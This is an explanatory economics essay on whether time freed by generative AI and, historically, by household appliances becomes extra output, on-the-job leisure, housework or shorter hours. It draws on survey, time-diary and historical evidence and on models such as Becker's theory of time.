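# Does Time Freed by Automation Become Extra Output or Extra Leisure?

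## What counts as time freed by automation, and where can it go?

If an office worker is paid for 40 hours a week and a new program lets her finish the same work in 38, the program has saved her two hours. Time saved is the extra time the same work would have taken without the tool, whether the tool is a program, a washing machine or a faster train. Two hours is a realistic figure for an office worker today. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, covers Americans who used generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that write text or code on request). It reports that in November 2024 these users saved an average of 5.4% of their working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

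The worker and her employer can use the two hours in at least eight ways. The table shows how each affects gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of the goods and services a country produces), the hours the employer pays for, and the worker's welfare, which includes her income, effort and free time.

| Where the two hours go | GDP | Paid hours | The worker's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same output | Rises, if someone buys it | No change | Rises if her pay does |
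| Better quality | Rises only if prices or statistics reflect the improvement | No change | Little change |
| Other tasks | Depends on what the tasks produce | No change | Depends on whether she prefers them |
| Checking the tool's work | No change | No change | No change, or a fall |
| On-the-job leisure | No change | No change | Rises |
| Leaving earlier | No change | Fall for hourly staff; often no recorded change for salaried staff | Rises if her pay holds |
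| Unpaid work at home | No change, or a fall if the household stops buying a service | As for leaving earlier | Depends on the chore |
| Fewer staff | No change at first | Fall | Falls for whoever loses the job |

### Destinations inside the firm

If she works the full 40 hours at her new pace, she produces 40/38 of her old output, about 5.3% more. Labor productivity, which is output divided by paid hours of work, rises by the same 5.3%. But the employer has to find a buyer for the extra output. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) describes how a firm may cut staff if its productivity keeps climbing while demand for its products barely grows. Suppose twenty people do the same job and each saves two hours. Their 800 hours of work now take 760, which nineteen people can cover. Labor productivity rises by 5.3% in both cases, but in this one the firm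 sells no more than before, and GDP does not grow until the twentieth person finds other work.

Improvements in quality are harder to measure. A lawyer who spends the two hours rereading a contract still delivers one contract for the same fee, so statisticians who add up fees will find no change even if the client is better off.

Moving to other tasks can matter to workers even when output stays flat. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025 and asked whether each of their tasks gave them a sense of achievement. In their model, welfare depends on consumption, leisure and a term M = Σ ωᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the time a worker gives to task i and ωᵢ is how fulfilling the worker finds it. A tool that takes over dull work raises M, while one that takes over work the person enjoys lowers it, even if both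 save two hours. The share of fulfilling work rose in some Korean occupations and fell in others. On average, a single task supplied about 70% of a user's total time saving, so the effect on M depends heavily on whether the user enjoyed that task.

Some of the two hours may never have been free, because somebody has to write the prompts and check the results. Suh and Oh treat this as a friction. If a worker completes τ of a task in an hour, the tool raises that by a proportion α, and prompting, checking and coordination take away κ, her new rate is (1 + α)τ − κ. Someone who answers ten letters an hour and gains 30% would reach thirteen, but if prompting and checking take up the equivalent of four letters, she answers only nine. Of the 156 tasks that at least 30 respondents had chosen, ten took longer with AI, and most of those involved physical coordination or customer complaints. An estimate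 of time saved that ignores checking is too high.

### On-the-job leisure and leaving early

On-the-job leisure is paid time that a worker spends on breaks, idling or working at an easier pace. It raises her welfare without changing labor productivity, since output and paid hours stay the same. The St. Louis Fed economists thought this was likely when workers finish sooner without their employers' knowledge. In Korea, Suh and Oh asked workers for their total weekly hours and for the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. On-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of AI users' time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

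Users who saved more time reported a larger gain in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh held the change in output constant. The gain was small, with a saving of five percent of working time, the two hours in the example, associated with a rise of about 0.2 on a scale from −5 to +5. People who like the tool may overestimate the time it saves them, so the link may not be causal.

Workers had leisure of this kind long before AI. *Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2015) analyzed 35,548 one-day diaries of American employees from 2003 to 2012. The average employee spent 34 minutes per workday at work but not working, about half of it eating, and a third reported no such time. Over five days, the average is 2 hours 50 minutes. A worker who took both saved hours as on-the-job leisure would add 70% to that.

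Some idle time at work comes from weak demand rather than loafing. Employers tolerate it when orders are low, because laying off trained workers and hiring again later can cost more than keeping them. Burda and colleagues found that when unemployment was higher, fewer workers reported any idle time, but those who did reported more of it, and total idle time rose. If idle time grows after a firm adopts AI, weak demand may be part of the reason.

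If the worker leaves two hours early instead, the effect on paid hours depends on her contract. An hourly employee loses two hours' pay unless her rate goes up, and measured productivity rises because the same output now takes 38 paid hours. A salaried employee keeps her pay, and her employer's records may still show 40 hours, so that her free Friday afternoon appears in no productivity figure. Flexible schedules make it harder to distinguish leaving early from on-the-job leisure. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* reports that Zoom, which sells workplace software and so has an interest in the answer, found people using the time AI saved them for errands and exercise in the middle of the workday.

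### Unpaid work and the third-party test

Exercise is leisure, but an errand may not be. Economists separate leisure from household production, meaning unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning and childcare, with the third-party test. An activity is household production if the household could pay someone else to do it. The economist Margaret Reid devised the test in 1934. Payne adopts a 1977 wording by Hawrylyshyn in *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, a guidance note for the international body that maintains the rules of national accounting. Under that wording, a hired person must be able to provide the service "without changing their utility to the members of the household".

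Sleep, leisure and commuting fail the test because nobody can do them for someone else. For this reason, *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) leaves out the portion of car use that goes to commuting or leisure trips.

Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objected that the test sets an implicit market standard for work done outside the market. The test also fits childcare awkwardly. A babysitter can mind a child, but many parents would deny that hiring one leaves the value of the afternoon unchanged. Nor does the test measure enjoyment. Payne cites American data from 2013 in which people's strongest feeling was negative during 14% of their unpaid work time and 27% of their paid work time. On those averages, a worker who swaps two hours at the office for two hours of chores may be better off without having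 gained any leisure.

GDP leaves out nearly all of this unpaid work. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, explains that unpaid work generates no transactions to track and that many countries have never run a representative survey of how people spend their time. Bridgman estimates that household production would have made up 16% of American GDP in 2024 if GDP had included it.

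If a worker goes home early and cooks the dinner her family used to order from a restaurant, GDP falls even though the family still has dinner. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, warn that an innovation that moves activity into the home may even appear to reduce productivity in official statistics. They also suggest that the test for what counts as production could be widened to include work that a household could hand to an algorithm.

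### Four ways of measuring time use

Recall surveys ask people to estimate from memory how they used their time. They are quick and inexpensive, and most of the evidence on AI at work comes from them. The St. Louis Fed team reminded AI users how many hours they had worked in the previous week, then asked how many more they would have needed to do the same work without AI. To answer, users had to imagine a hypothetical week. Small changes in the questionnaire can also affect the results. The team later revised its 2024 results because it had changed the order of the questions.

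The correct answer to the question depends on whether a worker counts idle time in her hours. Take the worker who finishes in 38 hours and idles for two. If she reports a 40-hour week, the correct answer is zero, because she would have needed the same 40 hours without the tool. If she reports 38 hours, the correct answer is two. Answers can also include time that was never freed. Someone who has AI translate a document she would otherwise have left unread may answer "three hours", though without AI she would not have translated it at all.

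Suh and Oh partly avoided this problem by asking separately about active hours, the change in time for each task, and output compared with a level of 100 before AI. The answers still rest on memory. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's American survey series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, respondents choose from brackets that stop at "more than 4" hours, so the data don't distinguish someone who saves ten hours from someone who saves five. Surveys of workers also miss people who lost their jobs to automation. The St. Louis Fed notes that estimates based on these surveys may therefore be too low where firms automate whole tasks and lay people off. They may be too high where workers ease up.

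A time diary is a record of everything a person did during one day, in order, with times, so nobody has to imagine a different week. Burda and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, whose staff sort diary entries into more than 400 activities and note where each took place. Earlier studies had found that people recall longer workweeks than their diaries show, but Burda and colleagues found the two almost equal, at 41.4 hours recalled and 41.7 in the diaries. They suspect this is because they counted all time at the workplace, idle or not. If so, people include their breaks when they recall a workweek, and the AI question really is ambiguous.

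Diaries also have limitations. Each person records a single day, so researchers cannot compare the same person's time before and after she adopts a tool. They also cannot tell an easier pace from a hard one, because people record both as "working". Activities done at the same time are hard to record, and Payne lists them among the areas that need the most work.

The AI effect is also small compared with ordinary drift in how people use their time. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saved 2.16% of all American work hours in the first quarter of 2026, or about ten minutes per workday if spread over all full-time workers. Coyle and colleagues find that most of the detailed activities in the American survey shifted by only about five minutes over two decades. Ten minutes divided among several uses would be hard to detect.

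Payroll and tax records do not rely on anyone's memory, and they can show layoffs that worker surveys miss. However, payroll records measure hours paid for. The draft of the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution Concerning the Measurement of Working Time* (2008) separates these from hours actually worked, which exclude holidays, sick leave, meal breaks and ordinary commuting. Even hours actually worked include short rests for tea, coffee or prayer, so some on-the-job leisure counts as work by definition. A salaried employee's payroll record may show the 40 hours in her contract regardless of how she spends them, and tax records often show earnings but no hours.

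Software logs record what people do with a program as they use it. Coyle and colleagues compare the topics of conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini against the American time diaries. People turn to the chatbot disproportionately for education, household management and dealing with banks or public services, and much less for cooking and housework. But the share of conversations on a topic doesn't measure the share of time people spend on it. Government and civic obligations, for example, take up a share of conversations several orders of magnitude larger than their share of people's days. Logs also end when the user closes the window, so they don't show whether she then went back to work or out for a walk.

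### The assumption that saved time goes back into work

Many economists who project the effects of AI assume that the reinvestment share, the fraction of saved working time that goes into producing more paid output, is 100%. This lets them turn one survey number into an estimate of growth. A standard model of production treats a worker who does 40 hours' work in 38 as supplying more labor, so the forecaster needs data only on hours, wages and time savings, not on breaks, early departures or housework. The St. Louis Fed economists used this method to convert savings of 1.4% of all work hours into a potential productivity gain of 1.1%, and warned that official statistics might not show it. The Bank of Korea's comparable figure was 1.0%. Samil Oh, who ran the Korean survey with Donghyun Suh, told Asia Business Daily that the calculation assumes workers used all the saved time for additional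 production, and the newspaper accordingly reported the 1.0% as an upper limit.

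## When people become more productive, do they work less?

As people have become more productive, they have taken part of the gain as time off. In *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, Huberman and Minns (2005) estimate that the average American worker's year fell from 3,096 hours in 1870 to 1,878 in 2000, while output per hour rose many times over. How much time off people took, and whether they would do the same again, depends on how households weigh time against money.

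### Becker's theory of time

The American economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of that choice. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treated the household as a small factory. It buys goods, adds its own time and produces the things it actually wants. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, and sleeping takes a bed and a night. Every activity therefore has two costs: the price of the goods, and the wages a person gives up by not working during that time. If an activity uses b units of goods at price p, and t hours of a person who could earn w an hour, its full price is

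π = pb + tw

In Becker's model, the household's budget covers time as well as goods. The constraint is Σpx + wΣT = V + wH, where x is the goods used in each activity, p is their prices, T is the hours each activity takes, w is the hourly wage, V is income from sources other than work and H is the total hours available. Becker called the right-hand side full income, which is roughly what the household would have if it worked every available hour. The household spends this income on goods or, by giving up earnings, on time away from work.

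For a worker who earns $20 an hour, a $10 paperback that takes eight hours to read has a full price of $170, counting her time at her wage, and a $60 dinner that takes two hours has a full price of $100. If her wage rises to $22, the book's full price goes up 9%, to $186, and the dinner's only 4%, to $104. Other things equal, Becker expected people in her position to shift from activities that use a lot of time to those that use a lot of money, and so to spend more hours at work.

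This way of counting doesn't need a separate good called leisure. Few people would call childcare or haircuts leisure, though both take a lot of time. A night at an expensive nightclub is leisure, but it costs more in money than in time.

### A 10% raise

A worker who makes $20 an hour earns $800 in a 40-hour week. After a raise to $22, she can earn the same $800 in about 36.4 hours, or $880 in 40. The income effect is the tendency to work less because she can now afford more time off. The substitution effect is the tendency to work more because each hour off now means giving up $22 instead of $20.

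To separate the two effects, suppose she gets the raise but loses $80 a week of other income. If she works 40 hours, she still has the $800 she had before, but each hour off now means giving up more pay, so she might work 41 hours. If she then gets the $80 back, she is richer and might take more time off, working 39 hours. In this made-up case, an income effect of two hours outweighs a substitution effect of one. With other tastes, she could have ended up at 42. Becker was clear that theory alone cannot settle which effect is stronger.

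The income and substitution effects don't apply directly to a salaried worker with fixed hours. Suppose she earns $800 a week under a 40-hour contract, and a new program lets her work 10% faster. Her pay stays the same, so there is no income effect. An extra hour of work still earns her nothing, so there is no substitution effect. She can ease off, or she can produce more and hope for a promotion, but she cannot trade hours for money at $22 each, 10% above her current $20. The gain goes to her employer until her pay or contract changes. Becker noted that employers partly control working time in the short run, but that over longer periods people can move to jobs with different hours. For salaried staff, then, the two effects work over years, and they are more likely to show up in vacation allowances and retirement ages than in the length of the workday.

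### Lottery winners

A lottery prize makes people richer without changing their hourly wage, so studying winners isolates the income effect. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) summarizes two such studies. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners cut their earnings by about $10 for every $100 of unearned income, and Golosov and colleagues (2024) found that American winners cut theirs by about $50.

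An extra $80 a week would lead the worker on $22 an hour to work about 20 minutes less at the Swedish rate and about 1 hour 50 minutes less at the American one. The studies agree that people work less when they have more money, but the American estimate is about five times the Swedish one. Both probably miss the effect of changes in employers' schedules. A prize winner who would like a four-day week still has to find an employer who offers one, whereas employers' schedules can change when a whole country becomes richer.

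### Keynes's forecast and the record since 1870

The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected the income effect to be much stronger than the substitution effect. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. He thought people would by then have met their absolute needs, the ones they feel regardless of what others have, though their desire to outdo others might have no limit. Since most people would still want some work, he suggested sharing what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

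Keynes was about right on living standards. Krusell (2016), in *How much will you work in the future?*, estimates that consumption has risen almost fourfold since the Second World War alone. Hours fell too, but to nowhere near fifteen a week. Huberman and Minns's estimates of annual hours per worker are as follows.

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,853 | 1,878 |
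| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,758 | 1,653 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,696 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,696 | 1,463 |

The decline was uneven. In these four countries, hours fell by between 15% and 25% from 1913 to 1929, much faster than productivity growth alone would suggest. Historians cited by Huberman and Minns point to wider voting rights, stronger unions and the campaign for an eight-hour day, which the International Labour Organization took up when it was founded in 1919.

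The series also joins two kinds of data. The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers, while those from 1950 are averages for all workers, including part-timers. When Huberman and Minns compared the two methods for Denmark, the results differed by only 17 hours in 1950 but by 161 in 2000, so some of the recent decline reflects more people working part-time rather than shorter full-time hours.

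### What share of each year's gain became time off?

For decades, macroeconomists assumed that productivity growth doesn't change how much people work. Total hours per working-age American showed no trend after 1950 even though wages rose, so the usual models had the income and substitution effects cancel exactly. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) argues that postwar America was the exception. Across countries and over the longer run, hours fell by a little under 0.5% a year. In the paper's model, the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect at every level of income, so hours keep falling slowly as long as productivity grows.

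If productivity grows by a factor γ each year, hours change by a factor γ^(−ν). Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) give typical values in their slides: productivity grows 2% a year and hours fall 0.4% a year, so ν is about 0.2. Output per person then grows by about 1.6% a year. People therefore took about 20% of each year's productivity gain as shorter hours and about 80% as more output.

For someone on a 40-hour week, a 2% gain in productivity frees about 47 minutes, of which she would take just under 10 as leisure. The worker with the 10% raise would cut her week from 40 hours to about 39¼ and earn about $863, much closer to working 40 hours for $880 than to cutting her week to 36.4 hours. On these figures, the long-run reinvestment share has been about 80%.

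If people take 20% of productivity growth as time off and productivity keeps growing at its historical pace, Krusell projects a 33-hour week in fifty years. With hours falling 0.4% a year, reaching a 15-hour week would take about 245 years. Keynes in effect assumed that people would take a much larger share, about 35%. British workers worked 47 hours a week in 1929. To work 15 hours and live eight times better, they would have had to become about 25 times as productive per hour.

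*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hours fall by 0.15% when productivity rises by 1%, so about 15% of each year's productivity gain goes into shorter hours. This is a little below Boppart and Krusell's figure. The paper also finds that 35–40% of the rise in world productivity since 1800 went into shorter hours, which seems to support Keynes's share. This figure is higher because it compares the start and end of the whole period. Productivity rose 24-fold and output per person only 15-fold, so by 2025 people were producing about 37% less than they could have if they had worked as long as people did in 1800.

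How far the 20% can guide a forecast depends on one number in the model, σ, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Boppart and colleagues assume that people work until the value of another hour's pay just offsets the effort, or wc^(−σ) = ψh^(1/θ), where w is the hourly wage, c is consumption, h is hours, ψ is how unpleasant the work is, and θ is how readily people vary their hours. If all consumption comes from wages, a 1% rise in the wage changes hours by (1 − σ)/(σ + 1/θ) percent. When σ = 1, the two effects cancel and hours stay the same.

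Boppart and colleagues use σ = 1.7 and θ = 0.5, which gives a 0.19% fall in hours. Esposito and Zhang use the same θ but set σ at 0.6, a value they defend with the lottery studies, and the same formula gives a 0.15% rise. Economists who disagree only about σ can therefore disagree about whether people work more or less as a country becomes more productive. The long-run evidence favors the higher value, because a σ below 1 is hard to reconcile with 130 years of falling hours. But those years also brought new laws, pensions and schools, and the model attributes their effects on hours to individual preferences.

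### Richer and poorer countries

Comparing countries today gives a similar number. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) found that hours were about 0.15% lower for each 1% of extra GDP per hour. It used household surveys from 80 countries and focused on the 48 with the most comparable data. Adults in the poorest third of countries worked 28.5 hours a week on average, counting those without jobs, and adults in the richest third worked 18.9. About three quarters of the gap came from a smaller share of adults working in the richer countries, and a quarter from shorter weeks for those who did.

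Within most countries, people with higher wages work fewer hours, but in the richest countries, including the United States, hours are flat or rise with the wage. Becker anticipated something like this. Two people with different wages in the same year have much the same cars, shops and appliances, so they differ mainly in what they earn per hour, and the substitution effect is strong. A person today and a person in 1900 differ both in their wages and in the goods and services available to them. So a survey showing that well-paid Americans work long hours is weak evidence of what will happen when everyone's pay rises.

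Gethin and Saez (2026) doubt that income has much effect on working hours. In *How Much Does the World Work?*, they used surveys from 160 countries and found only a weak link, with hours per adult lowest in poor and rich countries and highest in between. Their wider sample probably explains part of the difference from Bick and colleagues, who dropped surveys that covered only part of the year. Hours do fall with development among the young and the old, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schooling and public pensions. Once they account for both, national income no longer predicts hours in those age groups.

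Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, worked an average of about 30 hours a week in 1900 and work about 30 now. Men's hours fell, but women's paid hours rose by enough to make up for it. These figures leave out unpaid work at home, so they do not show that women had less free time than before.

This is the most serious challenge to the 20% figure, but it doesn't refute it. A country that becomes richer can afford more pensions and schooling. If voters use higher incomes to pay for earlier retirement, that is a collective income effect. Andreescu and colleagues take roughly this view, and call their 0.15 a "political" elasticity. They date most of the fall in hours to 1860–1980, when unions and workers' parties gained strength. But this effect depends on a collective decision, which productivity growth does not guarantee.

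### Why American hours levelled off

American hours per worker fell slowly from 1950 to about 1980 and then stopped falling. Over the half-century after 1950, they fell 6%, compared with 29% in France and 38% in Germany. The two best-known explanations are taxes and labor-market institutions.

In 2004 the economist Edward Prescott argued that European taxes explained why Americans worked 50% more than Germans, French and Italians by the early 2000s, though not in the early 1970s. Taxes on both earnings and purchases reduce what an hour of work buys. At a wage of $20 an hour, a worker can buy $11.67 worth of goods in a country that taxes earnings at 30% and purchases at 20%, but $15.24 worth in one with rates of 20% and 5%. She gives up less by taking an hour off in the first country, which encourages her to work less (the substitution effect). Ordinarily the tax would also make people poorer,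 which pushes them to work more. But if the government returns the money as pensions or health care, the average household is no poorer, and only the substitution effect remains.

In a 2005 paper, Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote attributed most of the gap to unions and regulation instead. An individual can rarely negotiate six weeks off, but a union or a parliament can get it for everybody. The United States has no legal minimum for paid leave. Huberman and Minns found that Germans had 42.5 days of vacation and public holidays in 2000 and Americans had 20, and that this difference accounted for 45% of the gap between the two countries' annual hours. A shorter working week explained 5%, and differences in how many people worked explained the rest. They also found that stronger unions went with shorter working weeks after 1970.

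*Global Working Hours*, the research paper behind Gethin and Saez's article, compares the two accounts directly. It finds that higher labor taxes go with shorter hours, both between countries and within them over time, as Prescott would expect. Controlling for government transfers only partly weakens this link, but controlling for limits on working time and the size of the formal sector, where employers must follow such limits, removes it. This favors regulation as the explanation, although high-tax countries also tend to have strict rules on hours, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

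Historical evidence also counts against a purely tax-based explanation. American workers worked about 2,900 hours a year when US GDP per head reached $5,000, around 1910. French workers worked 2,045 when France reached that level in 1950. Europeans also had more than twice as many days off in 1900, long before the modern welfare state. Huberman and Minns suggest that commuting played a part, because workers in sparsely populated countries could live near their jobs, so an extra day of work required less travel. They conclude that policies on hours might not transfer between the continents. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's experience to dispute both their method and that conclusion.

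Krusell adds an explanation that fits either account. Wage inequality widened from the late 1970s and pay stagnated for most American workers, so they had little extra income with which to buy time off. He also points to the tax cuts of the 1980s, baby boomers reaching their prime working years and more women taking paid jobs, though the last two affect hours per person more than hours per worker. To match the American data, Boppart and colleagues had to assume that paid work was about 5.5 times as costly for women in the 1960s as in 2008. They offer no independent measure of that cost, so their model's good fit is weaker support than it looks.

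### Better things to do with free time

People may also work less because free time has become more attractive, even if their wages stay the same. Aguiar, Bils, Charles and Hurst argued in 2017 that better video games and computers had made time at home more valuable to young American men, and that this helped explain why they were working less.

The idea fits Becker's framework, in which people can become more productive in their free time as well as at work. A television that makes evenings at home more enjoyable lowers their full price, so the substitution effect now favors time off. The income effect now favors work, because people who get more out of each free hour want more goods to go with it and have to work to pay for them. Becker thought productivity had probably grown faster at work than at home, but he cited a study by John Owen that gave recreation a role in shortening hours.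 American hours fell more in the first thirty years of the twentieth century than in the next thirty, and Owen attributed the difference to a steeper fall in the price of recreation in the earlier period.

*Cheap Thrills*, a more recent study of recreation prices, also found that people worked less where recreation became cheaper. This held across regions of the US, demographic groups and countries, and the effect remained strong in a full model that also included wages. If cheap entertainment caused part of the long decline in hours, the 20% share overstates how much time off people take because they are better paid. Hours could also keep falling in a decade when productivity hardly grew, which Boppart and Krusell's model rules out.

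## Did household appliances give people more leisure?

American housewives seem to have gained very little free time from household appliances during the first two-thirds of the twentieth century. Yet in Becker's model, which treats the household as a small factory, appliances should free up some time, because a washing machine lets a family produce the same clean clothes with less of its own time.

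In the 1974 Scientific American article *Time Spent in Housework*, the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as such women had about fifty years earlier. This was despite electricity, running water and a range of appliances having reached most American homes in between.

Vanek's early figures came from time diaries. With funding from the Purnell Act of 1925, researchers working with the US Department of Agriculture asked more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, to record everything they did for seven days. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, Ramey (2008) used the original reports and found an average of about 52 hours of household production a week. The figure differed little between farms and towns, or between the 1920s and the 1950s. Housewives in a 1965 national diary survey recorded about the same. In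 the early studies, women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as much time on household production as women without them.

### Servants, germs and shopping

Household appliances saved time. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that an American housewife in 1950 could, on her own, keep her family as clean and healthy as a middle-class household of 1850 had with a staff of three or four. But without the staff, she had to do their work as well as her own.

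Ramey estimates that servants worked eight hours a week for the average American household in 1900 and one hour by 1950, after the country restricted immigration. Many families had also hired laundresses or sent their washing to commercial laundries, and the washing machine brought that work back into the home. One well-off wife in the 1920s told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd that "my labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

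The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the failure of housework hours to fall the "Cowan Paradox", put more weight on rising standards. Appliances spread just as the public was learning that germs cause disease and that diet affects health. A mother who believed that a dirty kitchen could kill a child had good reason to spend the time she saved on more cleaning. Poorer families were furthest below the new standards. Around 1900 they often lived on bakery bread, sausages and canned goods, and did without clean clothes because they could not spare the labor.

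Some of the saved time went into other chores. Housewives in 1965 spent less time on cooking and clothes than housewives in the 1920s, but more on caring for others, shopping, traveling to stores and paying bills.

Appliances still benefited the people who used them, though not by giving them more free time. Their homes were cleaner, their meals were better, and an hour of housework was less exhausting. Time diaries don't measure these benefits.

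Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* reports that the average housewife worked 50 to 60 hours a week, both in the early studies and half a century later. In the later studies, only a full-time job changed that figure much, and women who had one cut back on cooking and cleaning. This suggests that housework was more flexible than it looked, and that other demands on a woman's time affected her hours more than her appliances did.

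### Why a cheaper machine may not free any time

Economic theory does not actually predict that appliances reduce housework. A household with a better machine can spend less time on each load, or it can wash more clothes. Ramey sets out a model in which the result depends on how easily equipment can take the place of a person's time. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, written ε. In the model,

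paid hours ÷ household production hours = a + b(w/q)^(ε − 1)

where w is the hourly wage, q is the cost of using household equipment, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on tastes and technology. Suppose appliances halve in cost while wages stay the same, so that w/q doubles. If ε is 2, the second term doubles and the household shifts its time toward paid work. If ε is 1, nothing changes. If ε is 0.8, the term falls by 13%, and the household moves toward housework. In twentieth-century America, households used more equipment per hour of housework as wages rose relative to appliance prices. From the strength of that link, Ramey put ε at about 0.8, an estimate she regards as no more than suggestive. When she looked directly at the ratio of paid hours to household production hours, she found that wages and appliance prices had almost no effect on it.

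### A century of household production

Many economists nevertheless believed that housework had fallen sharply, relying on Stanley Lebergott's estimate that housewives' weekly hours fell by around 42 between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced this estimate to two sources. One was a dissertation on 60 Pennsylvania families in 1912–1914, in which housewives estimated that they worked 56 hours a week at home. Lebergott mistakenly used the household total of 102 hours, which included work by hired help and other relatives. The other source was a hypothetical example by the social reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman.

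Ramey's own estimates include childcare and shopping. Women aged 18 to 64 did 47 hours of household production a week in 1900, 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005. Compared with 1900, men did 7 hours more a week in 1965 and 13 hours more in 2005. The average for both sexes barely changed over the century. Work per household fell by 38%, but households shrank by 44%, so the work per person stayed about the same.

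The figures before 1965 need some care. Ramey used a study from the 1920s to measure how housewives' hours varied with their children and schooling, then applied that pattern to the population in other years. A baby under one added 17 hours a week, while electricity and plumbing made no measurable difference. Her early estimates for housewives can therefore change only with families and schooling. To check the method, she fitted a formula to the 1965 survey and used it to predict the hours of housewives in the 1920s. It predicted 51.8 hours a week, and they had recorded 52.7. If appliances had greatly reduced housework, the prediction should have been much too low.

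The large drop came between 1965 and 1975, when women's household work fell by nine hours a week. Among housewives, most of the decline was in cooking, washing up and caring for clothes. Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than the vacuum cleaner and the washing machine had. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes.

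In *Housework now takes much less time*, Jonathan Gershuny and Teresa Harms dispute Vanek's conclusion, using the original diaries of American rural women and matching most of the early diarists to census records. They found a continuing decline in cooking and cleaning, which extra childcare and shopping partly offset. This is compatible with a fairly flat total, because time saved on cooking can go to shopping, which is also household work. Unlike Ramey, they attribute most of the shift to changes in behavior, partly because of labor-saving technology, rather than to smaller families or paid jobs.

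### Leisure since 1965, and what to do about childcare

The diaries from more recent decades are much better, and they do show a gain in leisure. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) compared national surveys from 1965 to 2003. Men gained roughly 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week, mainly by doing less paid work, and women gained roughly 4 to 8, mainly by doing less housework.

The ranges are wide because people disagree about what leisure is. The table gives the gains reported in Aguiar and Hurst's 2006 working paper, which covers non-retired adults aged 21 to 65 and adjusts for changes in age, schooling and family. The last row combines their figures for total work with their estimate of the effect of counting childcare as unpaid work.

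| What counts as leisure | Men, hours a week | Women, hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, socializing, sport, gardening, pets and playing with children | +6.4 | +3.8 |
| The same, plus sleep, meals and personal care | +6.4 | +4.9 |
| The same, plus looking after and teaching children | +7.9 | +6.0 |
| All time outside paid work and housework, including childcare | +7.9 | +7.7 |
| All time outside paid work, housework and childcare | +6.1 | +5.8 |

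Women gained about as much leisure as men under the fourth definition but little more than half as much under the first. Aguiar and Hurst left childcare out of housework because hardly anyone pays someone else to raise a child completely. This reasoning makes sense for parenthood as a whole, but less so for routine tasks such as changing diapers at night.

Changes in the survey also make the childcare data hard to compare over time. Working women recorded 2.6 more hours of childcare a week in 2003 than in 1993, after almost no change in the previous three decades. The 2003 survey put new emphasis on time with children and recorded who was present during each activity, so it may have counted as childcare some time that earlier surveys classified differently. Aguiar and Hurst checked a separate set of diaries that children had kept and found that parents' time with them rose by half an hour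 at most. The recorded increase in childcare accounts for the whole fall in women's leisure, on the narrowest definition, between 1993 and 2003.

Men's measured gain in leisure comes partly from how breaks are classified. Their hours of paid work, excluding breaks and commuting, fell by 6.4 a week, but their total time at work and commuting fell by 11.6. The difference came mainly from a decline in breaks at work, which Aguiar and Hurst count as work. A man who used to have his coffee in the factory canteen and now has it at home is therefore recorded as having more leisure, though he may be no better off.

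### Did appliances send women out to work?

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) argues that the saved time went into paid jobs, because electric appliances freed women from the home and so helped bring them into the labor force. In its model, which follows Becker, households decide whether to buy the new equipment. As more of them do, housework needs less labor and more wives take jobs.

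According to Ramey, Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan traced this result to the model's assumptions that people cannot choose their hours freely and that equipment and labor combine in fixed proportions. A family in the model that gets a new machine therefore has little chance to keep working and raise its standards, as Mokyr thought families did.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Electricity, running water and appliances spread mostly between 1900 and 1950, yet total hours of paid work in the United States fell relative to household production from 1900 to 1960. Women's household production fell by six hours a week up to 1965, but men's rose by about as much.

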